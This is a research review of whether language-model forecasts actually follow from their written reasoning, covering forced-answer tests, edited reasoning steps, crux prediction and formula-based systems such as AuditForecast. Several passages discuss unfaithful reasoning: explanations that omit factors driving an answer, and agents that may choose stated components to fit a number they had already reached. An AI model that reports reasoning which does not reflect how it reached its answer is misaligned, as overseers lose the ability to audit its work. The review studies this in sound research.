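Sarfati and colleagues did use a probe for this purpose with the 8B model. Across the removals and insertions, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't. They call the probe a "lie detector", which seems too strong. Its estimates come from the same runs that produced the forecasts, so if a run happened to end with more confidence, the estimate would probably reflect that whether or not the missing article was the cause. The probe does show that the activations contain information about the forecast that isn't in the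 text. But it gives only one number, so it can't show which article or step made the difference.

### Forecasting without the reasoning

A more direct test is to remove the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues put an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the 32B model to answer immediately. The forced answer matched the model's usual one on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from Al Jazeera. The model's confidence hardly depended on reasoning either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between confidence with and without reasoning on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on those questions and by less on the Al Jazeera sets.

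A match of 67% is more striking than it sounds, because reasoned answers don't always match each other. Even at the least random setting tested, on average only 66% of the 8B model's runs on a question gave the most common answer to that question. The 32B model may be more consistent, but its reasoned answers are unlikely to always agree.

When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer only 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

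These results show that the 32B model could usually have reached its answer without writing anything, but the writing may still have influenced the answer when it was there. A merger forecaster might guess 50%, then multiply her component probabilities, get 50% and announce it. If the product had been 20%, she might have announced 20% instead, so her forecast can depend on the calculation even when it matches her first guess.

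Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer one explanation for why models so often reach the same answer with written reasoning as without it. They compared direct and reasoned answers to multiple-choice questions from three small models. In their main example, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, the more confident the direct answer was, the more likely the reasoning was to support it, and the shorter the reasoning was, with less on why the other options were wrong. Written reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34%, but lowered it on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%. Most forecasting questions are more like the common-sense ones, because no calculation settles them. Multiplying a chain of stated probabilities is more like algebra, so written steps might matter more there.

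Sarfati and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether a model's forecast follows from the probabilities it writes down for each step. Their forecasting models are small by current standards, and they give an open-ended answer with a confidence rather than the probability of a stated event. The researchers altered articles or removed the reasoning entirely, but they never changed a number in the reasoning. A leading model that writes down 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 for the steps of a merger might behave quite differently.

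### Altering the written steps

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) traces experiments on the faithfulness of models' reasoning back to 2023. That year, Turpin and colleagues hid cues in questions to see whether models' explanations would mention them, and Lanham and colleagues edited models' reasoning or cut it short to see whether the answer changed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) later compared the factors that affected models' answers to medical questions with the factors their explanations presented as important. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on GPT-4o's answer, but the explanations seldom mentioned it.

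Written steps seem to matter more for some tasks than for others. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' reasoning with random reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 4% at multiplication but stayed above 99% at addition, presumably because it could add without writing anything down. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks at length before setting out its steps, did depend on those steps for addition. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 28% when the steps were randomised, but randomising the earlier thinking made almost no difference.

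Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which DeepSeek-R1 had undergone, makes answers depend more on the reasoning. Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that similar training can make reasoning less faithful. They inserted plausible but flawed arguments at the start of 12 open models' reasoning and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful.

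The two papers measure different things. Fu and colleagues checked whether nonsense in the reasoning lowered accuracy. Han and colleagues required the model to explain any departure from the inserted argument, so a model that silently dropped a bad argument and answered correctly would fail their test. That behaviour might suit someone who wants good forecasts, but not someone who wants to audit them. The disagreement matters for forecasting because the Eternis 8B model had the same general kind of training.

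The obvious way to test a decomposed forecast is to edit one sub-estimate and measure the change in the final probability, but a search found no experiments that did this. In the merger example, a researcher could cut the chance of regulatory approval from 0.7 to 0.4 in the model's own text, correct any later line that repeated the product, and ask for the forecast again. The researcher would need to average many runs because random variation could easily hide the change, which would be only 11 points if the model had averaged the product with a direct estimate.

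Somov and colleagues ran the closest test, though not on forecasts. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer, so every edit to the steps has exactly one correct result. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a list as true or false and adding up the points. In another, it checks a factual claim by answering yes-or-no questions that together determine the verdict. They edited the steps, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes introducing one, and asked the model for the final answer again.

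The table shows how often the final answer followed from the steps, before and after the edit.

| Task | 12 models, before | 12 models, after | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Checking factual claims | 70% | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| Checking claims against a table | 29% | 48% | 66% | 77% |
| Working out what a program returns | 46% | 30% | 74% | 17% |

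Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, followed an edited grading list as often as its own unedited one. When the researchers changed a value in its record of a program's steps, its answer followed from the new value only 17% of the time. Before the edit, its answers had agreed with its steps 74% of the time, so checking agreement alone would have greatly overstated how much the steps affected its answers. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model has to add up the list to get a grade, but a capable model can work out a program's result directly from the code.

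Forecasting is probably closer to the programming task, because a model can usually answer the whole question directly, as the forced answers showed. However, no fixed rule makes it an error to ignore an edit in a forecast. If someone changed the regulator's chance from 0.7 to 0.1 for no reason, a model with good evidence for 0.7 might be right to ignore the change.

The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so fixing one bad component may not repair a forecast. Stronger instructions to follow the steps helped only a little, but training models to follow edited steps helped much more. Letting an external tool work out the answer from the steps largely removed the problem. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so models that reason at length might follow edits better.

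### Predicting where forecasts will disagree

Splitting a question into sub-questions before forecasting amounts to predicting which sub-questions will matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested one version of that prediction in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. They define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

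Their main test used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano forecast each game nine times, each time using a different pairing of scouting reports on the two teams. The same model also read all the reports and predicted which factual questions the forecasts would differ on. The researchers then compared the nine forecasts two at a time and extracted the questions on which each pair actually differed.

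For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would decide it. One actual disagreement was about how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues measured the match between predicted and actual cruxes by pooling 25 of each for every game and grouping questions with the same meaning. The overlap is the share of groups that contain both kinds. As a baseline, they shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels among the same 50 questions. They repeated the test with 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and also tried reading the cruxes from a single finished forecast.

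| Source of the proposed cruxes | Overlap with actual cruxes | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, read from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, read from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The baseline is the overlap expected if the predicted and actual cruxes were random samples from one pool of questions, which is a demanding standard. An overlap below it means that the cruxes on each list mostly resembled others on the same list. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing. The actual cruxes were more specific, for example, and in basketball 91% of them stated a value, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. But asking for more specific predictions didn't raise the overlap, so vagueness was not the whole problem.

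The Metaculus result is harder to interpret because GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question alone, while the smaller GPT-5 nano searched the web before making the forecasts. On whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the forecasts differed over the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts. Without search results, GPT-5.4 could have named these only from its training. The size of the gap on Metaculus is also uncertain, because a second set of predictions changed it by about ten points, although the overlap stayed below the baseline.

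A factor on which every run agrees doesn't count as a crux, even if it is important. Suppose all 30 forecasts included the assumption that Frontier was short of cash. That might be the main reason they all showed a serious risk of bankruptcy, but it couldn't explain why one was 20% and another 40%. A decomposition written beforehand could therefore identify what drives every forecast but miss all the reasons they differ. One that fails this test may still influence the forecast, but it is a poor guide to why the same model's number changes from run to run. Comparing several finished forecasts would be a better way to find out.

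The actual cruxes may not drive the forecasts either. Reber and colleagues didn't change the answer to a crux and rerun the forecast, and they gave every crux equal weight. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts had the same predicted winner despite their disagreements.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a crux matters to the outside world rather than to the model's own forecasts. The researchers gave eight models recent news and 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose a crux, a smaller question that would be answered within a set 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when that answer became known.

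Movement is scored in bits, a measure of how much beliefs changed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the moment of the largest movement, picked with hindsight. For a market at 50%, those scores correspond to moves of about 7, 5 and 21 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Part of any movement may come from other news from the same day.

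Knowing the answer to a good crux did improve forecasts. When Dai and colleagues told three other models the answers to Claude's questions, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Those answers weren't available at the time of the forecast, so a forecaster who includes the same sub-question in a decomposition has to estimate its answer and can expect less benefit.

Small differences in wording could make a sub-question almost worthless. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's sub-question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002, because traders had already taken most of the news into account.

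## Trials of decomposition in language-model estimation and forecasting

Several research groups have tested whether language models estimate or forecast better when they break a question into parts. Their methods range from adding one sentence to a prompt to requiring a formula that produces the final number.

### Fermi problems

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presented an early benchmark of Fermi problems for language models. It contains about 1,000 problems from quizzes and olympiads and 10,000 simpler artificial ones. Each has a solution written as a small program and the facts it needs. Even models trained on these problems were wrong by a factor of about 100 on average, roughly as bad as people's direct estimates of extreme quantities.

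Some of the models' correct answers came from meaningless breakdowns. For example, a program could estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago by dividing the city's 2.5 million people by the 40,000 seats in a baseball stadium. This gives 62.5, the same figure Tetlock and Gardner got from sensible components. The estimate follows from its components, but they have nothing to do with pianos. The program would still get full credit on a benchmark that scored only final answers.

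The order in which a prompt asks for the answer and the breakdown still matters, although the models of 2021 are obsolete. A November 2026 study of small language models on Fermi problems used a revised prompt that asks for the answer before the factors. A language model writes its text in order, so factors written after the answer can't change it. Asking for the factors can affect the answer only if the model reasons about them before writing its answer, or if knowing that it must list them changes how it approaches the question. Even a breakdown that didn't affect the answer may help a reader spot a bad one.

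### Prompts that ask for a breakdown

The easiest way to get a decomposed forecast is to ask for one. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The prompts contained no news.

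The table shows results for the prompts most like decomposition and for two others. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Only a probability | – | 13.4 |
| A probability for each period before the deadline, then a combination | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| A probability for each key event or factor, then a combination | +0.007 | 16.7 |
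| A Fermi estimate from smaller parts | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| A prior, updated for each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| The frequency of similar past events first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 |

Only the harm from the updating prompt was statistically significant in the main analysis. A prompt had to change the score by more than about 0.011 to be distinguishable from chance, and by even more after correcting for 37 comparisons. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from the other decomposition prompts.

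The breakdown prompts all moved forecasts further from 50%. This may have made them less accurate, because the models weren't good enough at these questions to justify much confidence. Their Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But the shift away from 50% can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, since asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts as far as the Fermi prompt did without making them less accurate.

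The updating prompt told the models to produce a new estimate for each piece of information, but gave them no information beyond the question. They had to draw it from memory, and may have double-counted facts that had already influenced their priors. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts. The only significant effect in the main analysis was again harmful, with a prompt written by superforecasters raising the Brier score by 0.023. This effect was not significant in a simpler analysis after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt tells the model to give the odds of the event, list two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each statement is true, and then give the odds "all things considered".

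Those components can't determine an answer, because the law of total probability also requires the probability of each related statement and the probability of the event if that statement is false. Without them, the prompt leaves the weighting of each conditional estimate up to the model. Forecasts from this prompt averaged 50%, higher than any model's average across all the prompts, which ranged from 41.5% to 44.8% for the models whose averages the paper gives. One possible reason is that considering a series of helpful developments raised the models' estimates.

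These trials measured only whether the prompts improved scores. The prompts asked models to combine their component estimates, but nobody compared the final forecasts with those estimates, so it isn't clear whether the worse scores came from the estimates themselves or from how the models used them.

### Sub-questions forecast without knowledge of the main question

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that the forecasting company FutureSearch tried with newer models. The company used software agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters in the country by the end of the year. It then tested decomposition on 500 of them.

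For each question, one agent wrote three to five sub-questions that it expected to be informative. GPT-5 researched and forecast these sub-questions without knowing the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then received the original research, the additional research and the sub-question forecasts, and gave a probability for the main question.

A forecaster that isn't shown the main question can't adjust its estimate for a sub-question to support a preferred overall answer. The agent that writes the sub-questions is given the main question, so its choice of sub-questions could still favor one answer, although it doesn't make the estimates.

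Bosse and colleagues found that using sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of samples. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, but it falls slightly short of the usual threshold.

The gain may have come from the additional research. The final forecaster received everything the comparison forecaster had, plus findings on several further topics. The agents also did most of this extra research two days later, on October 23 instead of October 21, so they could have found newer information. A fairer comparison would have given the comparison forecaster an equal amount of additional research on the main question, done on the same day.

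It was also unexpected that the improvement came from better calibration. A Brier score combines calibration error, resolution (the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't) and a term that depends only on how often events happen. Sub-questions cut calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008, but resolution got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. If the sub-questions had mainly uncovered decisive facts, resolution should have improved.

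The sub-questions seem to have corrected a general tendency to overestimate probabilities. Across the full set, every model's average probability was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Thinking about the obstacles to an event may have lowered the estimates. If so, a simple adjustment based on past forecasts might have worked about as well with less effort. Chance may also have contributed, since Gemini's calibration error without sub-questions was 0.013 on all 1,499 questions, half its value on the 500 questions.

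This design does not require the final forecast to follow from the sub-forecasts. The agent is instructed to write varied and uncertain sub-questions, but their answers don't have to determine the answer to the main question, so in most cases there is no estimate recomposed from the sub-forecasts to compare with the final one. The final forecaster is instructed to use the sub-forecasts if they are helpful and "be careful not to anchor to them too much", so it could read the research, ignore all the sub-forecasts and still follow its instructions.

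### A base probability and a list of multipliers

AuditForecast, Cao and colleagues' system, instead uses a formula to produce the final probability. The agent first searches briefly to establish the current situation, then decides whether a quantitative model suits the question. If one does, the agent commits to it before looking for the data it requires, then runs code to calculate a base probability. If none does, the agent estimates the base probability from its reading. It looks for further factors only after it has this base, then checks them for overlap and sets their odds multipliers. The formula combines these multipliers with the base probability.

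One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The most recent price was $296.71, so the shares had to rise by 1.1%. The agent assumed that the price was equally likely to drift up or down, and that its daily changes had a standard deviation of 1.53%. The required rise was 0.72 standard deviations, which gave a base probability of 0.236, or odds of 0.308.

The agent adjusted the odds for three factors. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 because stock index futures had fallen overnight, by 0.78 because the shares had risen above $300 on four recent days but closed above it on only one of them, and by 1.12 because of good earnings and a share buyback. This lowered the odds to 0.229, so its final forecast was a probability of 0.19. The shares closed below $300.

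Three agents designed for long research reports assigned probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43 to the same event. The one at 0.45, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, assumed that daily changes had a standard deviation of about 1% and that the shares needed to rise 0.7%. Those assumptions imply a chance of about 24%, but its report put the chance at 30% to 40%. The report then suggested that the starting point for a threshold like $300 might be nearer 50%, and settled on 0.45. This forecast is almost twice what the stated assumptions imply, though each sentence in the report sounds reasonable.

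Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on several hundred questions that resolved in April and May 2026, because a single outcome can't show which method is better. They compared it with the same models working as ordinary search agents, which gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability. The table shows Brier scores for GPT-5.4.

| Questions | Ordinary search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
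|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket, stocks | 0.1063 | 0.0950 | 0.1265 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.1599 | 0.1257 | 0.1582 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.2538 | 0.2517 | 0.2540 |
| Kalshi, all | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |

AuditForecast also improved the scores of two cheaper models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on both markets. However, every question resolved within a week of the forecast, and many were about whether a price would be above some level. Standard models of price movements suit such questions unusually well. On Polymarket, the improvement was large for cryptocurrency and tiny for sports. The results are little evidence of how well AuditForecast would work on questions like the merger, where a forecaster has no comparable model for the steps.

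### Where the gain came from

AuditForecast changes how the agent searches and has it calculate a base probability, list factors separately and combine them by formula. To separate the effects of these changes, Cao and colleagues ran versions of the system on 37 events with GPT-5.4.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base probability alone, searching before choosing a model | 0.0882 |
| Base probability alone, choosing a model before searching | 0.0802 |
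| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Factors added or subtracted as percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Factors combined in prose | 0.0815 |
| Full system without the check that factors are outside the base | 0.0817 |
| Full system without the check that factors are independent | 0.0824 |

The full system's Brier score was 0.0051 better than that of the version that combined the evidence in prose. This is the most direct evidence here that mechanical combination helps, but the difference is too small to trust on 37 events. When the researchers ran the full system five times on 50 events, its forecasts for the same event had an average standard deviation of about four percentage points. With that much variation, the Brier scores of two runs of the same system on 37 events would typically differ by about 0.005.

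Choosing the model first improved the base probability's score by 0.0080, more than the later steps did, and halved the number of searches. The small sample limits this comparison too, but a larger test also suggests that most of the system's accuracy comes from the base probability. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base alone scored 0.0980 and the full system 0.0938. Two statistical time-series models, given a year of past data for each question, scored about 0.124.

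The factors therefore improved the score by about 0.004 in both tests. The full system beat the ordinary search agent by 0.012 across all the Polymarket questions. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions differ, but it suggests that about two-thirds of the gain came from the base probability and the targeted search behind it, and a third from the factors. Only part of that third would come from using a formula instead of prose.

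In the smaller test, adding factors to the base made the forecasts slightly worse in four of the five versions. Only the full system, with both checks and the odds formula, did better than the base alone. If that pattern is real, listing more considerations can easily make forecasts worse, and the checks are as important as the arithmetic.

On events where the agent merged related factors, it kept an average of 1.12 factors with the check for independence and 2.62 without it. The check also reduced the shift in the forecast from 0.244 to 0.153 in log-odds. The smaller shift is about four percentage points from a base of 50%. The Brier score on these events improved from 0.104 to 0.088. The unchecked version seems to have done worse mainly because several multipliers reflected the same news.

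Cao and colleagues also tested whether any explicit calculation would do as well as AuditForecast. They told agents to list evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights however they liked. On 149 questions, this method scored worse than AuditForecast on both markets. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, for example, it scored 0.1241 against AuditForecast's 0.1151.

The agents in this trial nearly always started at 50% and added or subtracted the weights. One wrote "Final = 0.50 - 0.13 = 0.37." That forecast follows from its stated parts, but the agent had no reason to start at 50%. If similar events happen 10% of the time, someone who starts at 50% needs a lot of evidence to get down to 10%.

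### Checking the factors afterwards

Because AuditForecast records its factors, Cao and colleagues could check them once the outcomes were known. They gave a language model each forecast and its outcome, and had it search for what had happened in between. On questions about share prices, the model rated 73% of the factors as having moved the forecast in the right direction and 66% as having multipliers of a reasonable size. Where the size was wrong, the agent had overstated the factor much more often than understated it.

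These percentages probably make some factors look better than they are and others worse, because the judge knew how each question had turned out. On a day when the whole market rises, any optimistic factor can look right. A multiplier of 0.85 also changes the odds only slightly, so even a good one will often point the wrong way. Scoring forecasts with and without each type of factor over many questions would be a better test.

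If the agent overstates factors, shrinking the multipliers is a natural correction. In the Apple example, halving all three adjustments on the log-odds scale would raise the forecast only from 0.19 to 0.21.

The judge also looked for important developments that the agent could have known about, and found that the agent had included 74% of them. The agent listed news about an Iran ceasefire as a factor in only about half of its forecasts that resolved on April 22, though that news was a main cause of a broad rise in share prices and often appeared in the agent's own search summaries.

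One drawback of using a formula is that it can leave out relevant facts. An agent writing in prose can let a fact influence its number without saying how much. In AuditForecast, the formula provides no way for a fact in the search summary to affect the final number unless the fact is also in the base or the factors. If an omission causes an error, the written record shows exactly where it occurred, which helps people improve the system but doesn't correct the forecast.

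### Code as one piece of evidence

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses calculation more cautiously. It trains a language model to search news archives and forecast the same event on several dates, and rewards it for accurate probabilities once the outcome is known. The model is instructed to use code for the parts of a question that it can calculate, such as chains of conditional probabilities, the chance that at least one of several things happens, and averages across scenarios.

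Under the instructions, the model should calculate only with numbers it found in its research, and skip the calculation if it would have to invent them. It should treat the result as one piece of evidence, not as the final answer.

AuditForecast breaks both of AlphaBet's rules. Its multiplier of 0.78 for Apple's failure to stay above $300 was a judgment, not a measured quantity, and it used the formula's result as its forecast. AlphaBet's rules keep guesses from looking more precise than they are, but they allow the final number to differ from the calculation. They would also rule out many ordinary decompositions, since nobody can look up the chance that a regulator will approve a particular merger.

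Training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 events. Most of these events had several possible outcomes, so the scores are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The untrained model had the same tools, and Ye and colleagues did not test a version without the instructions about code, so the improvement isn't evidence that those instructions help.

Another of their experiments suggests that calculation contributed little. They saved the articles that each version of the model had found, without the results of any calculations, and gave them to models that could neither search nor run code. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained one's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which the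 trained model could do without code.

The trained model scored 0.628 when working only from its own saved articles, almost the same as its 0.626 with the full set of tools. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the models without tools had different instructions and the researchers scored their unusable answers more leniently. But if combining probabilities in code had been important to the forecasts, taking it away should have hurt them more.

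Ye and colleagues also tested a method called BLF on the untrained model. In BLF, the model keeps a written record of its current probabilities, a base rate and the evidence so far, and explains what each new finding implies. This improved its score from 0.731 to 0.671 (lower is better). BLF resembles the updating prompt that made forecasts worse in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial, except that here the model had real news to update on. However, the BLF score is for the average of four forecasts per question, and averaging usually improves accuracy by itself.

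One version of AlphaBet carries a notebook from one date to the next. Its instructions require the probabilities in the notebook to match the final answer, and training penalises a mismatch. This check only compares two copies of the same number. It can't detect a probability that the evidence doesn't support, because the evidence in the notebook has no numerical weights. The version with the notebook scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version without one.

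### Whether enforced arithmetic makes the components matter

A formula guarantees that changing a recorded component changes the final forecast, much as an external tool did in Somov and colleagues' experiments. This is an improvement on prose, where a model can give a forecast that doesn't follow from the reasoning it wrote.

In AuditForecast, the same agent estimates the base probability, lists the factors, sets their sizes and fills in the final number. The formula doesn't determine how the agent chooses the components. A model that can usually answer without written reasoning may arrive at a final number first, and it can then choose multipliers that produce that number.

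The agent has considerable freedom even in the part of the forecast that looks most objective. In one example, AuditForecast estimated the chance that the Seattle Mariners would beat the St. Louis Cardinals in an April baseball game. It used a standard formula based on the teams' winning percentages, 0.423 and 0.583. The formula gives Seattle a 0.34 chance with those inputs, but the agent reported a base of 0.47.

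According to the report, the agent had moved the winning percentages towards 0.500 because the season had just begun. That is sensible, but the report doesn't give the size of the adjustment, which determined which team was the favorite. Multiplying the odds by 0.90 for Seattle's poor record away from home and by 1.60 for its better starting pitcher raised the forecast from 0.47 to 0.56. The same multipliers would have raised a forecast of 0.34 only to 0.43.

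A second example concerned whether the singer Olivia Dean's music would have more than 206 million streams in a week. The agent expected 149 million on Spotify, and assumed that total streams are typically 1.45 to 1.55 times the Spotify figure. That gives 216 to 231 million, all above the threshold. Yet the agent gave a base probability of only 0.72, citing "moderate variance" around the ratio. If the ratio followed a normal distribution, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.20 to produce that probability, twice the width of the stated range.

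These two examples show that a reader can't reconstruct the base from the published inputs, and that an unstated choice can matter more than all the factors listed below it. Neither shows that the agent was aiming for a particular answer. Both events happened, so a higher base would have helped in the second case.

Some evidence suggests that the agent did not always choose factors to reproduce the number it would have given anyway. If it had, the formula and prose versions should have produced much the same forecasts. Their average scores differed, but by no more than repeated runs might. Comparing the two versions' forecasts question by question would be more informative and would not require waiting for outcomes.

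The multipliers were also fairly stable. When Cao and colleagues ran the system five times on the same events, GPT-5.4 often listed the same factor in different words. The direction was consistent for 86% of these recurring factors, and the size typically varied by about 8%. An agent tuning its multipliers to hit a target would have to change them whenever its base probability changed. But the total adjustment was often small, so an 8% variation in one multiplier could still reflect some tuning, and an agent could also reach its target by adding or dropping factors.

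The same repeated runs could provide a better test. If the agent is aiming for a fixed number, its factors should push the forecast down more in runs with a higher base and up in runs with a lower one. The researcher would have to allow for legitimate reasons for this pattern. For example, a run whose base already reflects good news from that morning should list one fewer favorable factor.

FutureSearch's forecasters answer the sub-questions without knowing the main question, which makes it harder to adjust their answers to fit a conclusion about it. But the final forecaster can still disregard those answers. AuditForecast prevents this by using a formula that includes every recorded factor, but neither system both hides the main question and uses a formula. Potash's puzzles did both, and the recomposed estimates beat the direct ones less than half the time, so preventing a model from adjusting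 its components doesn't by itself make them accurate.

A researcher could test for fitting directly by changing the base probability before the agent chooses its factors. In the Apple example, she could replace 0.236 with 0.40 and keep the evidence the same. The original multipliers would then give a forecast of 0.33. If the agent instead chose multipliers whose product was about 0.34, down from 0.74, the forecast would return to 0.19. That result could indicate fitting, but the agent might only have noticed that the new base was wrong and compensated for it. To tell these apart, she would also need trials in which the new base was as well supported as the old one, such as one calculated from a different but equally reasonable measure of how much the share price varies.
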